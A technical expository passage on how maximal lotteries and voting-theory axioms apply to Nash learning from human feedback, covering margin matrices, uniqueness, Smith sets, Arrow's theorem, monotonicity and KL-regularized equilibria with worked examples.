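Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time, much like a population of voters. In many cases, a mixture of rankings predicted the choices better than a single ranking. But the models also failed the test when they compared cities by population and isotopes by half-life, which have one correct order, so legitimate differences in values can't explain the inconsistency there.

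*Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles in such judgments mainly as measurement errors to filter out of the training data, though it accepts that some are genuine because responses can excel in different ways. NLHF keeps the cycles. If they reflect the preferences of the people the judge stands in for, this preserves information that a reward would lose. But the preference model also learns any cycles that are mistakes, and the Nash policy may then randomize between responses that people could easily rank.

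## The maximal lottery and how it is computed

When no response beats all the others, the Nash policy has to randomize, and the margins determine how often it gives each response. For a single prompt with n possible responses, the margin matrix M has entries Mᵢⱼ = P(i ≻ j) − 1/2, the margin of response i over response j. Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so Mᵢⱼ = −Mⱼᵢ and the diagonal is zero.

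A lottery p gives response i with probability pᵢ. Against an opponent who always produces response j, its average margin is the sum of pᵢMᵢⱼ over all i, which is the j-th coordinate of pᵀM. The lottery is maximal if

pᵀM ≥ 0 in every coordinate.

A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against each single response. It also wins at least half against an opponent that randomizes, because its win rate is then an average of its win rates against single responses. Brandl and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

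A policy has one lottery for each prompt. Since an opponent can choose a different reply to each prompt, the policy is unbeaten only if its lottery is maximal for every prompt that has some chance of appearing.

### Why a maximal lottery always exists

A lottery always draws with a copy of itself, because in pᵀMp each term pᵢMᵢⱼpⱼ cancels the term pⱼMⱼᵢpᵢ, leaving a total of zero. The player who commits second can therefore secure a draw by copying the other player's lottery. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so the minimax theorem applies, and the value of the game does not depend on who commits first. The value is therefore zero, and a lottery that guarantees it is maximal.

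Adding 1/2 to every entry of M turns the margins into win probabilities. This raises every average payoff by 1/2, so the value of the game becomes 1/2 and the maximal lotteries stay the same. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) uses this version under the name "Condorcet game". Alice and Bob each choose a candidate, and Alice's payoff is the share of voters who prefer hers.

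The copying argument also implies that a maximal lottery ties with every response to which it gives positive probability. Its average margin against itself is zero, and this is the weighted average of its margins against those responses. None of those margins is negative, so they must all be zero.

### The linear program

The result that a lottery can guarantee is the smallest coordinate of pᵀM. The best lottery is therefore the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

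maximize v
subject to Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ v for every response j,
Σᵢ pᵢ = 1, and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every response i.

Standard solvers find p and v in time that grows polynomially with n. The correct v is zero, so if the solver returns any other value (beyond rounding error), the matrix isn't antisymmetric, perhaps because it came from a judge with position bias.

The program is practical for a few hundred candidate responses, but not for everything a language model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token responses has 470 digits. Nobody can write down a matrix that large, so NLHF has to approximate the lottery by training a policy on samples.

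A good approximation may not need many responses, however. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that every election has a lottery over a number of options proportional to 1/ε² that loses by at most ε on average to any opponent. For ε = 0.05, that number is 400 times a constant, regardless of how many options the election has. In a general zero-sum game, the known bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. The result is encouraging for language models, but one still has to find the right few hundred or few thousand responses among all the others.

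### Solving a cycle of three

Three responses in a cycle are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. The lottery must use all three. If it used only A and B, for example, it would lose to an opponent who always produced A, and A alone loses to C. Since a maximal lottery draws against every response it uses,

c·p_C − a·p_B = 0 (against A),
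a·p_A − b·p_C = 0 (against B),
b·p_B − c·p_A = 0 (against C).

The solution is

p_A = b/(a + b + c), p_B = c/(a + b + c), p_C = a/(a + b + c).

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so if A's lead over B grows, C's probability rises. The same thing happens in rock, paper, scissors with a bonus for winning with rock. The bonus tempts players to pick rock, which makes paper a better choice, and in equilibrium only paper becomes more common.

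Munos and colleagues use a cycle to compare the lottery with a policy that maximizes reward. They start from three equal groups of labelers who each care about only one pair of responses, then change the groups' sizes by a small amount ε:

| Type | Share of labelers | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

Labelers who are indifferent about a pair split evenly, so the pair's margin is half the share of the type that cares about it. By the formula for a cycle, each response's probability equals the share of the type that cares about the other two. The lottery therefore gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε, as Munos and colleagues report.

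The average win rate against the other two responses is 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 for y₃ and 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks the responses in the same order. At ε = 0.01, a policy that maximizes this reward always produces y₁, and at ε = −0.01 it always produces y₂. The lottery hardly changes, giving y₁ and y₂ 33.8% each in the first case and 32.8% each in the second.

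Munos and colleagues argue that the lottery is better aligned with the diversity of preferences, because each type prefers a different response and all three responses get a similar probability. The argument is reasonable when the types are nearly equal in size, but the lottery doesn't give each type a share in proportion to its size, and y₃ becomes less likely as type 3, which prefers it, grows. At ε = 0.1, type 3 makes up 38% of the labelers but y₃ gets a probability of 23%, while type 1 makes up 23% and its preferred response gets 38%.

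### When the lottery is a single response

If no two responses are tied, the maximal lottery is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem about Nash policies, and the proof is short. For a lottery that always produces y, the vector pᵀM is y's row of M, and the lottery is maximal exactly when no entry in that row is negative. Without ties, every entry except y's zero against itself must then be positive, so y beats every other response.

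Conversely, if y is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is the one that always produces y. Any other lottery loses on average to an opponent who always produces y, because that opponent draws when the lottery picks y and wins on average when it picks anything else.

Liu and colleagues give an example with both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Each entry is the probability that a labeler prefers the response in the row to the one in the column:

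| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, but y₄ beats all three. The lottery always produces y₄, although y₄'s largest majority is only 53%. Without y₄, the formula for a cycle would give y₂ a probability of 2/3 and y₁ and y₃ 1/6 each.

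The example also shows that the lottery doesn't always change smoothly. Suppose a few labelers change their minds, so that y₃ beats y₄ with 51%, and everything else stays the same. There is then no Condorcet winner, and the new lottery gives y₃ a probability of 1/2 and y₂ and y₄ 1/4 each. A shift of two percentage points in one comparison has cut y₄'s probability from 100% to 25%. With only two responses, the maximal lottery is majority rule, and it jumps from one response to the other at 50%, just as a reward maximizer does. The smoothness in Munos and colleagues' example depends on the cycle persisting as ε changes.

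### When there is more than one

A population can have more than one maximal lottery. If there are only two responses and they tie, every lottery over them is maximal. There can also be several without ties. Suppose twelve labelers compare four responses. A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and D beats A, each by 8 votes to 4, while B and C both beat D by 7 votes to 5. One maximal lottery gives A, B and C probability 1/3 each. Another gives A probability 1/5 and B and D 2/5 each. Every mixture of the two is also maximal.

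If D's lead over A grows slightly, the lottery over A, B and C loses to D and is no longer maximal. If the lead shrinks slightly, the lottery over A, B and D loses to C. The maximal lottery can therefore change abruptly even if no majority preference reverses.

These coincidences are rare. Brandl and colleagues show that populations with more than one maximal lottery form a negligible set, since an arbitrarily small change in preferences can leave only one. If the number of labelers is odd and nobody is indifferent, there is always exactly one maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt credit this result to Laffond and others (1997) and Le Breton (2005).

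An odd number of labelers is enough to make the maximal lottery unique, by a parity argument. The margin for every pair of responses, measured as votes for minus votes against, is then odd. This makes the determinant of the margin matrix odd, and so nonzero, for any group with an even number of responses. If there were two maximal lotteries, both would have to draw against every response that at least one of them uses, so both would solve the same system of linear equations. If the number of these responses is even, the nonzero determinant means that no lottery can solve the system. If the number is odd, removing one response leaves an even group with a nonzero determinant, so at most one lottery can solve it.

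More than one maximal lottery can exist only if the preference probabilities satisfy certain equalities exactly. Probabilities from a neural network almost never do, so in practice the lottery is unique. Near-equalities matter more, because small errors in the preference model can then change the lottery a great deal. A KL penalty makes the solution unique in every case.

### How many responses the lottery uses

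If the maximal lottery is unique, the number of responses it uses is odd. It cannot use exactly two, because one of them would beat the other and therefore beat the lottery. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves the general case using the fact that an antisymmetric matrix G with an odd number of rows has determinant zero, since det G = det Gᵀ = det(−G) = −det G.

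Suppose a unique maximal lottery p used an even number of responses. Set aside one of them, r, which leaves an odd number. Because the determinant for the remaining responses is zero, some adjustment to their probabilities leaves the lottery's result against each of them unchanged. If the adjustment worsens the result against r, reversing it improves that result. Brandl also shows that a unique maximal lottery strictly beats every response it doesn't use, so it still beats them after a small enough adjustment. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then gives a second maximal lottery, which contradicts uniqueness. The argument depends on the game's symmetry, and zero-sum games without it, such as matching pennies, can have a unique solution with two actions.

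Majorities also restrict which responses the lottery can use. The Smith set is the smallest set of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. Liu and colleagues call it the Condorcet winning set and prove that, when no two responses tie, the Nash policy uses only its members. If a lottery sometimes produced a response outside the set, an opponent could beat it by using the same lottery but redrawing until it got a member. The two would break even on average when the original lottery produced a member, and the opponent would win on average the rest of the time. If the original lottery never produced a member, the opponent could win with any of them.

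If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. If the set has three members, they form a cycle and the lottery gives each a positive probability. A larger Smith set may contain responses that the lottery never produces. In another example from Liu and colleagues, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁, while y₄ beats y₁ but loses to y₂ and y₃, all with majorities of 2/3. All four belong to the Smith set, because y₄ is part of the longer cycle y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄. But the lottery never produces y₄. It gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each, and this mixture wins 5/9 of its comparisons with y₄.

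Brandl's main theorem covers games with random payoffs, including games in which a coin flip decides each pair. It shows that, in a game with n actions, each set with an odd number of actions has the same probability, 2^(−(n − 1)), of being the set that the solution uses. For 21 responses, the lottery uses half of them on average, and the chance that it uses all of them is about one in a million. This is evidence against the claim by Liu and colleagues that NLHF can preserve preferences for every response. They cite as evidence that the Smith set almost certainly contains every response when there are many responses and the winner of each pair is random.

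Maximal lotteries use even fewer options when the preferences come from a population of voters. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig, with up to 30 options, in which the maximal lottery used fewer than four on average under several models of voters' preferences. In Brandl's random games, the average for 30 options would be 15.

### Other names and related rules

Wang and colleagues equate the von Neumann winner with the maximal lottery. They also point out that Chen and others (2022) appear to assume that a Condorcet winner exists, but that this winner may be a randomized policy. That makes it a von Neumann winner, which always exists, so the assumption always holds. Swamy and colleagues call the solution a "minimax winner", which is easy to confuse with the winner under Simpson and Kramer's minimax voting rule.

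The Simpson–Kramer rule picks the single response whose worst defeat is the smallest. Like the maximal lottery, it maximizes the worst-case margin, but it doesn't allow randomization. Suppose A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. Simpson–Kramer picks A, because A's only defeat is the narrowest. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2, so its most likely response is C.

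Simpson–Kramer can even choose an option that loses to all the others. Suppose three options form a cycle of two-thirds majorities, and a fourth loses to each of them by 51 to 49. Simpson–Kramer chooses the fourth because its worst defeat is much smaller than theirs. The maximal lottery never chooses it, because it is outside the Smith set.

Another variant keeps the randomization but ignores the size of the majorities. The payoff is 1 for beating the other option, −1 for losing and 0 for a tie. In the example with majorities of 65%, 60% and 55%, each option gets probability 1/3. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) calls this game the tournament game and notes its use as a model of electoral competition between two parties. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton studied the set of options that have positive probability in its solution and named it the bipartisan set. The corresponding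 set for the game with margins is called the essential set.

Without ties, the tournament game always has a unique solution, because every payoff between two different options is odd and the parity argument applies. It also requires only the winner of each pair, not the margin. However, a small error in a learned preference model can reverse a payoff. If the true probability is 0.501 and the model estimates 0.499, the margin is nearly right, but the payoff in the tournament game changes from 1 to −1.

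Fishburn allowed the payoff to be any odd function of the margin, so that reversing the margin reverses the payoff. This family includes Kreweras's version, which uses only the sign of the margin, and the log-odds that Zhang and colleagues used to train their policy. Brandl and colleagues reserve the name "maximal lottery" for the version with unmodified margins, the only one that satisfies both of their consistency axioms.

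## Which voting axioms maximal lotteries meet and which they break

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions a good rule should satisfy whatever the voters' preferences. RLHF and NLHF count as voting rules because both turn labelers' preferences into a distribution over responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare the two with an example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. These are the same rankings as in Liu and colleagues' example of five labelers, with colours in place of letters, so blue is the Condorcet winner but RLHF picks red.

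Borda's rule gives an option one point each time a person prefers it to another option. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda's rule picks red too. Siththaranjan and others proved in 2024 that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to unlimited data, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, ranks options by their Borda scores. In this population, the fitted reward predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although 60% prefer blue to red.

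Maura-Rivero and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons for each population, each time drawing two colours and a random person to choose between them. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model and a second against it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They trained a third copy with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. Neither policy had a KL penalty.

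| Population | Colour produced after PPO | Colour produced after SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people, red and blue only | Blue | Blue |
| The five people, all three colours | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | Green | Each about a third of the time |

The theory predicts these results, but the experiment made them easy to reach because the answer was a single word. SPO used vote shares counted directly from the dataset, so it didn't depend on a learned preference model. A tenth of each SPO batch was a uniform sample of the three colours, so SPO kept sampling all of them. SPO also had an increased entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. In the cycle, the maximal lottery gives the colours equal probabilities, which the bonus also encourages, so the result can't show which was responsible. A cycle with unequal majorities would have been a better test. The experiment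 shows that SPO can find a known lottery over three words when its payoffs are accurate, but not that it can do so over the responses to an ordinary prompt.

### Clones

All five people rank green directly below red, so green is a clone of red, meaning that nobody ranks any other option between them. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two under either rule. Adding green gives red five more wins, and RLHF switches to red. With nine inferior clones instead of one, red would win 94% of its comparisons on average and blue 60%.

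Clones, or nearly identical options, matter more for language models than in elections because a model can produce dozens of versions of an answer that differ by a word or two. Under RLHF, a mediocre answer can gain reward because the data contains many worse versions of it. Tideman proposed the axiom of cloning-consistency in 1987 to rule out this kind of effect in voting. It requires that adding clones of one option leave the probabilities of all other options unchanged.

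Maximal lotteries satisfy a stronger axiom called composition-consistency, which also determines how clones share their probability. Together, the clones get the probability that a single option in their place would get, and each clone's share of it is its probability in the maximal lottery over the clones alone. Suppose A, B and C form the cycle of two-thirds majorities, and A comes in three versions. If a majority prefers one version to each of the other two, that version gets all of A's 1/3. If the three versions form an equal cycle of their own, each gets 1/9. B and C keep 1/3 each in both cases.

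Real responses are rarely exact clones, since some labeler will usually rank another response between them. But if two responses' margins against every other response differ by at most ε, the lottery that treats them as exact clones loses by at most ε to any opponent. The true maximal lottery may be quite different from this one, because it can change abruptly when the margins change slightly.

Maximal lotteries violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which Maura-Rivero and colleagues define as the requirement that a choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. They conclude from the colour experiment that maximal lotteries satisfy IIA, but one successful case can't establish that, and their own cyclic population is a counterexample. With all three colours, each gets probability 1/3. If we remove one, two of the three people agree on which of the remaining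 colours is better, and the lottery always picks it. Adding an option leaves the lottery unchanged only if the lottery doesn't lose to the new option, as was the case with green.

Some researchers say that RLHF does satisfy IIA, but they mean a different condition, due to Luce. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Suppose people choose "cat" and "dog" equally often. Luce's condition then implies that adding "feline" as an equally popular third option cuts the probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3, even though "feline" is only a synonym for "cat".

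### Two axioms and one rule

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. The combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins, so a lottery that loses to nothing in either group loses to nothing in the combined group. Cubed margins don't average in this way, and the game that uses them as payoffs violates the axiom.

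Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. A rule here is a function that takes the share of voters with each ranking of any finite set of options and returns a convex set of lotteries. It must also be continuous, choose the preferred option when all voters agree about two options, and return a single lottery in all but a negligible set of cases. They prove that no deterministic rule of this kind satisfies both axioms.

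Young and Levenglick also proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can satisfy population-consistency and always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. Borda's rule, for example, satisfies population-consistency but can miss a Condorcet winner. With three options, the conflict already appears among electorates of at most nine voters, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026). Maximal lotteries meet both conditions by randomizing when there is no Condorcet winner.

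The 2026 paper proves the uniqueness theorem for finite numbers of voters and examines its assumptions. If a rule may return many lotteries whatever the voters' preferences, the rule that returns every lottery satisfies both axioms. If a rule may choose the option that the only voter rejects, reversing everyone's preferences before finding the maximal lottery also satisfies them. The theorem also requires an infinite supply of possible options. With a finite supply of at least five options, some rules satisfy both axioms but sometimes return lotteries that aren't maximal, though the paper states that any lottery they return is still approximately maximal. A language model with a maximum response length has a finite supply of possible responses, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

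How much the theorem supports NLHF depends on whether one accepts the axioms, and composition-consistency is open to dispute. Random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and implements that voter's favourite, satisfies population-consistency and cloning-consistency but not composition-consistency. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a pretrained language model to a random dictatorship whose voters are the people who wrote the training text. Suppose half the voters rank three options b-b′-a, a third rank them a-b′-b, and a sixth rank them a-b-b′. Random dictatorship gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each, since every voter who ranks one of the clones, b and b′, first ranks b first. Composition-consistency would instead require the clones' half to be split 2 to 1 between b and b′, because a third of all voters prefer b′ to b. It isn't obvious that voters who would rather have a should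 influence how that half is divided.

One can replace composition-consistency with the weaker cloning-consistency and still single out maximal lotteries, but only by also requiring the rule to choose Condorcet winners. This added requirement already assumes a form of majority rule.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must have no dictator, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how individuals rank those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic voting system that "circumvents Arrow's impossibility theorem". They base this on a theorem in Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), which changes Arrow's problem in two ways.

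One change is that the collective preference compares lotteries and doesn't have to be transitive. For single responses it is ordinary majority rule, which can produce cycles. The maximal lottery is maximal only in the sense that the collective preference favours no other lottery over it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe it as the first lottery in a collective ranking, but there may be no such ranking.

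The other change restricts how individuals compare lotteries. Brandl and Brandt assume that each person's preferences are continuous, convex and symmetric. This means that a function φ(p, q) can represent them, where φ is linear in each lottery, φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and the person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. The set of allowed preferences must also treat all options alike, allow complete indifference, include the reverse of every preference it contains, and allow people to rank an option below any group of up to four others.

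"Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences" proves that, with at least four options, a rule can treat all voters equally, respect unanimity and satisfy the paper's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives only if everyone has pairwise-comparison preferences. A person with such preferences favours lottery p over lottery q exactly when p is more likely to produce the response that person ranks higher. With at least five options, the only such rule adds up these preferences with equal weights. It ranks p above q when pᵀMq is positive, where M is the matrix of majority margins, so the lotteries it ranks best are the maximal ones.

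This restriction lets people rank responses in any order but ignores how strongly they prefer one to another. Someone who ranks A over B over C must prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to getting B for certain, even if A is barely better than B and C is a disaster. People who maximize expected utility fit the restriction only if they divide responses into two classes, good and bad, and are indifferent within each. In that case the rule reduces to approval voting.

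Pairwise-comparison preferences over lotteries can also be cyclic for a single person who consistently ranks a above b, b above c, and c above d. Let q be a lottery with a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d, and let r have a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d. The person prefers c to q, because q produces d 60% of the time, and prefers r to c, because r produces b 60% of the time. But q beats r with probability 10/25 and loses with probability 9/25, so the person also prefers q to r. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which Butler and Pogrebna (2018) found that people do make choices of this kind. Preference datasets can't show whether labelers would do the same, because labelers compare individual responses, not lotteries.

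Arrow's theorem therefore still holds for collective rankings of responses, and maximal lotteries avoid it by giving up the ranking. Their version of IIA is also compatible with the colour counterexample, because removing a colour doesn't change how the group compares lotteries over the other two, but can change which available lottery is best. Arrow suggested in 1951 that allowing probability distributions as outcomes might resolve the paradox.

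### Participation and efficiency

Under some voting rules, a person can get a better result by not voting. This can't happen with maximal lotteries if voters have pairwise-comparison preferences. Let p be a maximal lottery before a voter joins and q a maximal lottery afterwards. Then q doesn't beat p before the voter joins, and p doesn't beat q afterwards. The totals differ only by the new voter's preference, so that voter can't prefer p to q.

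A similar argument proves efficiency. If some voters preferred another lottery to the maximal one and nobody preferred the maximal one, the other lottery would beat it, but no lottery beats a maximal one. In particular, a maximal lottery never produces a response that every voter ranks below the same alternative.

This kind of efficiency ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose three people rank four responses a-x-b-c, b-x-c-a and c-x-a-b. Response x beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always selects it. Now suppose each person values their favourite at 1, x at 0.1 and the rest at 0. A lottery that gives a, b and c equal probabilities has an expected utility of 1/3 for each person, compared with 0.1 for x. Everyone would be better off with that lottery, but pairwise comparisons can't reveal this.

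### When more support lowers a response's probability

Monotonicity requires that an option never become less likely because some voters move it up in their rankings. Maximal lotteries violate it. Suppose y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with a majority of 2/3, so that each option has a probability of 1/3. If the majority for y₂ over y₁ grows to 3/4, the probability of y₃ rises to 3/7 and that of y₂ falls to 2/7, by the three-cycle formula. This happens because the extra votes for y₂ weaken y₁, the only option that beats y₃.

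This can happen with ordinary rankings too. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A-B-C-D |
| 20 | B-A-C-D |
| 45 | C-A-D-B |
| 10 | D-B-C-A |

The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and gives C 2/3. If ten delegates from the second group move A above B, A's probability falls to 1/8 and C's rises to 3/4. Borda's rule and random dictatorship don't have this defect, because moving an option up can't lower its score or reduce its number of first places. Maximal lotteries have it only when there is no Condorcet winner, since a Condorcet winner that gains support still beats every other option.

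The same example shows how voters can gain by lying. If ten delegates from the first group pretend to prefer B to A, the probability of A, their true favourite, rises from 1/6 to 1/4, and the probability of C, their third choice, falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Even one delegate gains slightly by doing this, whatever the strength of their preferences.

No attractive alternative to maximal lotteries fully prevents voters from gaining by lying. Brandl and colleagues cite a result from Gibbard (1977), which implies that with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only rules that prevent individuals from gaining by lying and never choose an option that everyone ranks below another. Groups of voters can still manipulate random dictatorships by coordinating.

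Brandl and colleagues also report that nobody can manipulate maximal lotteries when there is a Condorcet winner. This holds for a single voter with pairwise-comparison preferences, but some voters who maximize expected utility can gain by misreporting. Suppose three voters rank y-x-z, x-y-z and z-x-y, which makes x the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports y-z-x instead, the majorities form a cycle and each option is chosen with probability 1/3. The first voter gains if they value x less than the average of y and z. In practice, a labeler who sees one pair of responses and doesn't know how others voted will have trouble finding a misreport that helps them.

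### Other payoffs and imperfect preference models

Several of these properties don't depend on the exact payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ and ask which properties survive. The new game may treat the players differently, so they consider the first player's equilibrium policy. Assuming that no two responses tie, they find these necessary and sufficient conditions:

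| Property | Condition on Ψ, in addition to Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for all t < 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Always produces a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for all t > 1/2 |
| Also randomizes whenever there is none | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| Produces only members of the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

The last two conditions assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. The log-odds satisfy all three, so these properties give no reason to prefer margins to log-odds. The function t² satisfies the first two but not the third, and √t satisfies only the first.

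Using √t can make the equilibrium policy always produce a response that loses to every other response. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of 90%, and a fourth loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The fourth response guarantees a payoff of √0.49 = 0.70. Against an equal mix of the other three, each of those three gets an average of only (√0.9 + √0.5 + √0.1)/3, or about 0.66, so the equilibrium policy always produces the fourth.

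Shi and colleagues also use these conditions to study imperfect preference models, treating the model's estimate as Ψ applied to the true probability. Real errors vary between pairs with the same true probability, but the proof for Condorcet winners still holds if the model picks the right winner in every pair that includes the Condorcet winner and gives any response a probability of 1/2 against itself. An estimate of 0.95 where the true probability is 0.6 therefore doesn't affect the result.

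For the Smith set, the model must also be antisymmetric. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee this, but averaging over both orders of the responses makes a model antisymmetric. The policy then stays inside the Smith set as long as the model correctly predicts the winner of every pair with one response inside the set and one outside.

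Errors matter more in close contests, where a small one can reverse the winner and, as in the earlier example with y₄, change the lottery abruptly. Ma and colleagues show that with a strongly convex penalty on the policy, the distance between two games' equilibria is at most the distance between their payoff matrices divided by κ, which measures how sharply the penalty curves. A small error in the preference model then has a limited effect even if it reverses a majority, although the bound is loose when the penalty is weak.

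## The regularized game and when it agrees with reward maximization

NLHF uses the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF, and the penalty changes the solution of the game. The regularized Nash policy randomizes even when all labelers agree, and its most likely response isn't always the Condorcet winner. The policy can also differ from the RLHF policy even when a Bradley–Terry reward describes the labelers perfectly.

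### A penalty for both players

Munos and colleagues charge each player for leaving the reference policy μ. Written with margins, the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The second player's penalty has a plus sign because the game is zero-sum. Swapping the players still reverses the sign of the payoff, so the game remains symmetric and its value remains zero.

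The penalty weakens the guarantee that no rival beats the solution. The regularized Nash policy π* gets a payoff of at least zero against every rival π′, which means that

P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π* ‖ μ) − KL(π′ ‖ μ)].

A rival can therefore beat π* only if its KL divergence from μ is larger than that of π*, and its win rate then exceeds 1/2 by at most τ times the difference. The win rate of π* against μ itself is at least 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ μ). A win rate can't exceed 1, so KL(π* ‖ μ) is at most 1/(2τ), or 2 when τ = 0.25.

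RLHF often moves a policy much further than that. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run by Bai and others in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25, meaning that responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ times as likely as under that model. In the regularized game, a KL divergence of 25 is possible only if τ is 0.02 or less.

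### The fixed point

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ is fixed, and write P(y ≻ π′) for the average win rate of response y against it. The first player then has an ordinary RLHF problem in which this win rate is the reward. The exact solution from the first section applies, so the best response is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, and each is a best response to the other. Hence

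π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

The unknown policy appears on both sides, so finding it takes an iterative algorithm.

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. Existence follows from a version of the minimax theorem for payoffs that are concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's. The idea behind uniqueness is short. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Take the logarithm of each equation, subtract one from the other, multiply by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The normalizing constants drop out, leaving

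τ [KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)] = Σ (π₁(y) − π₂(y)) · (P(y ≻ π₁) − P(y ≻ π₂)).

The right-hand side is zero for the same reason that a lottery ties with a copy of itself. Both KL divergences must therefore be zero, so the two policies are identical. Without the penalty, τ is zero and the equation no longer constrains the divergences, which is why a population can have several maximal lotteries.

### Mixing without disagreement

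The exponential in the fixed-point equation is never zero, so π* can still produce every response that μ can. With only two responses, their win rates against any mixture of the two differ by exactly the margin between them, and the log-odds of A are

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(μ(A)/μ(B)) + (P(A ≻ B) − 1/2)/τ.

Suppose μ produces A and B equally often, every labeler prefers A, and τ = 0.25. The log-odds of A over B are 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the policy still produces B 12% of the time, entirely because of the penalty.

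Liu and colleagues link randomization to the absence of a Condorcet winner in the limit where τ goes to zero, which they justify by saying that τ is small in practice. How small it has to be depends on the margins. If 51% of labelers prefer A, τ must be about 0.002 for the policy to produce A 99% of the time.

One can separate the two causes by lowering τ and solving the game again, because mixing from the penalty fades while mixing from a cycle remains. One can't tell the cause from the output at a single τ. With a uniform μ, for example, three responses in an equal cycle each get a probability of 1/3 at every τ, and so do three responses between which all labelers are indifferent. Ye and colleagues count the randomness as a benefit of the penalty, since language models are supposed to be random, but RLHF with a KL penalty has the same benefit.

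A strong penalty can also cost the Condorcet winner its lead. Take the five people choosing a colour in the previous section, where blue is the Condorcet winner but RLHF picks red. If μ is uniform, the regularized Nash policy is:

| τ | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 5% | 64% |
| approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Red is the most likely colour whenever τ is above about 0.43. A strong penalty keeps π* close to μ, so a response's win rate against π* is close to its win rate against μ. Red has the highest win rate against μ because it always beats green. Borda's rule also ranks responses by average win rate, so a strong penalty brings back the answer that NLHF was supposed to correct. The unpenalized game is Condorcet consistent, but the regularized game is only approximately so, and only when τ is small compared with the margins.

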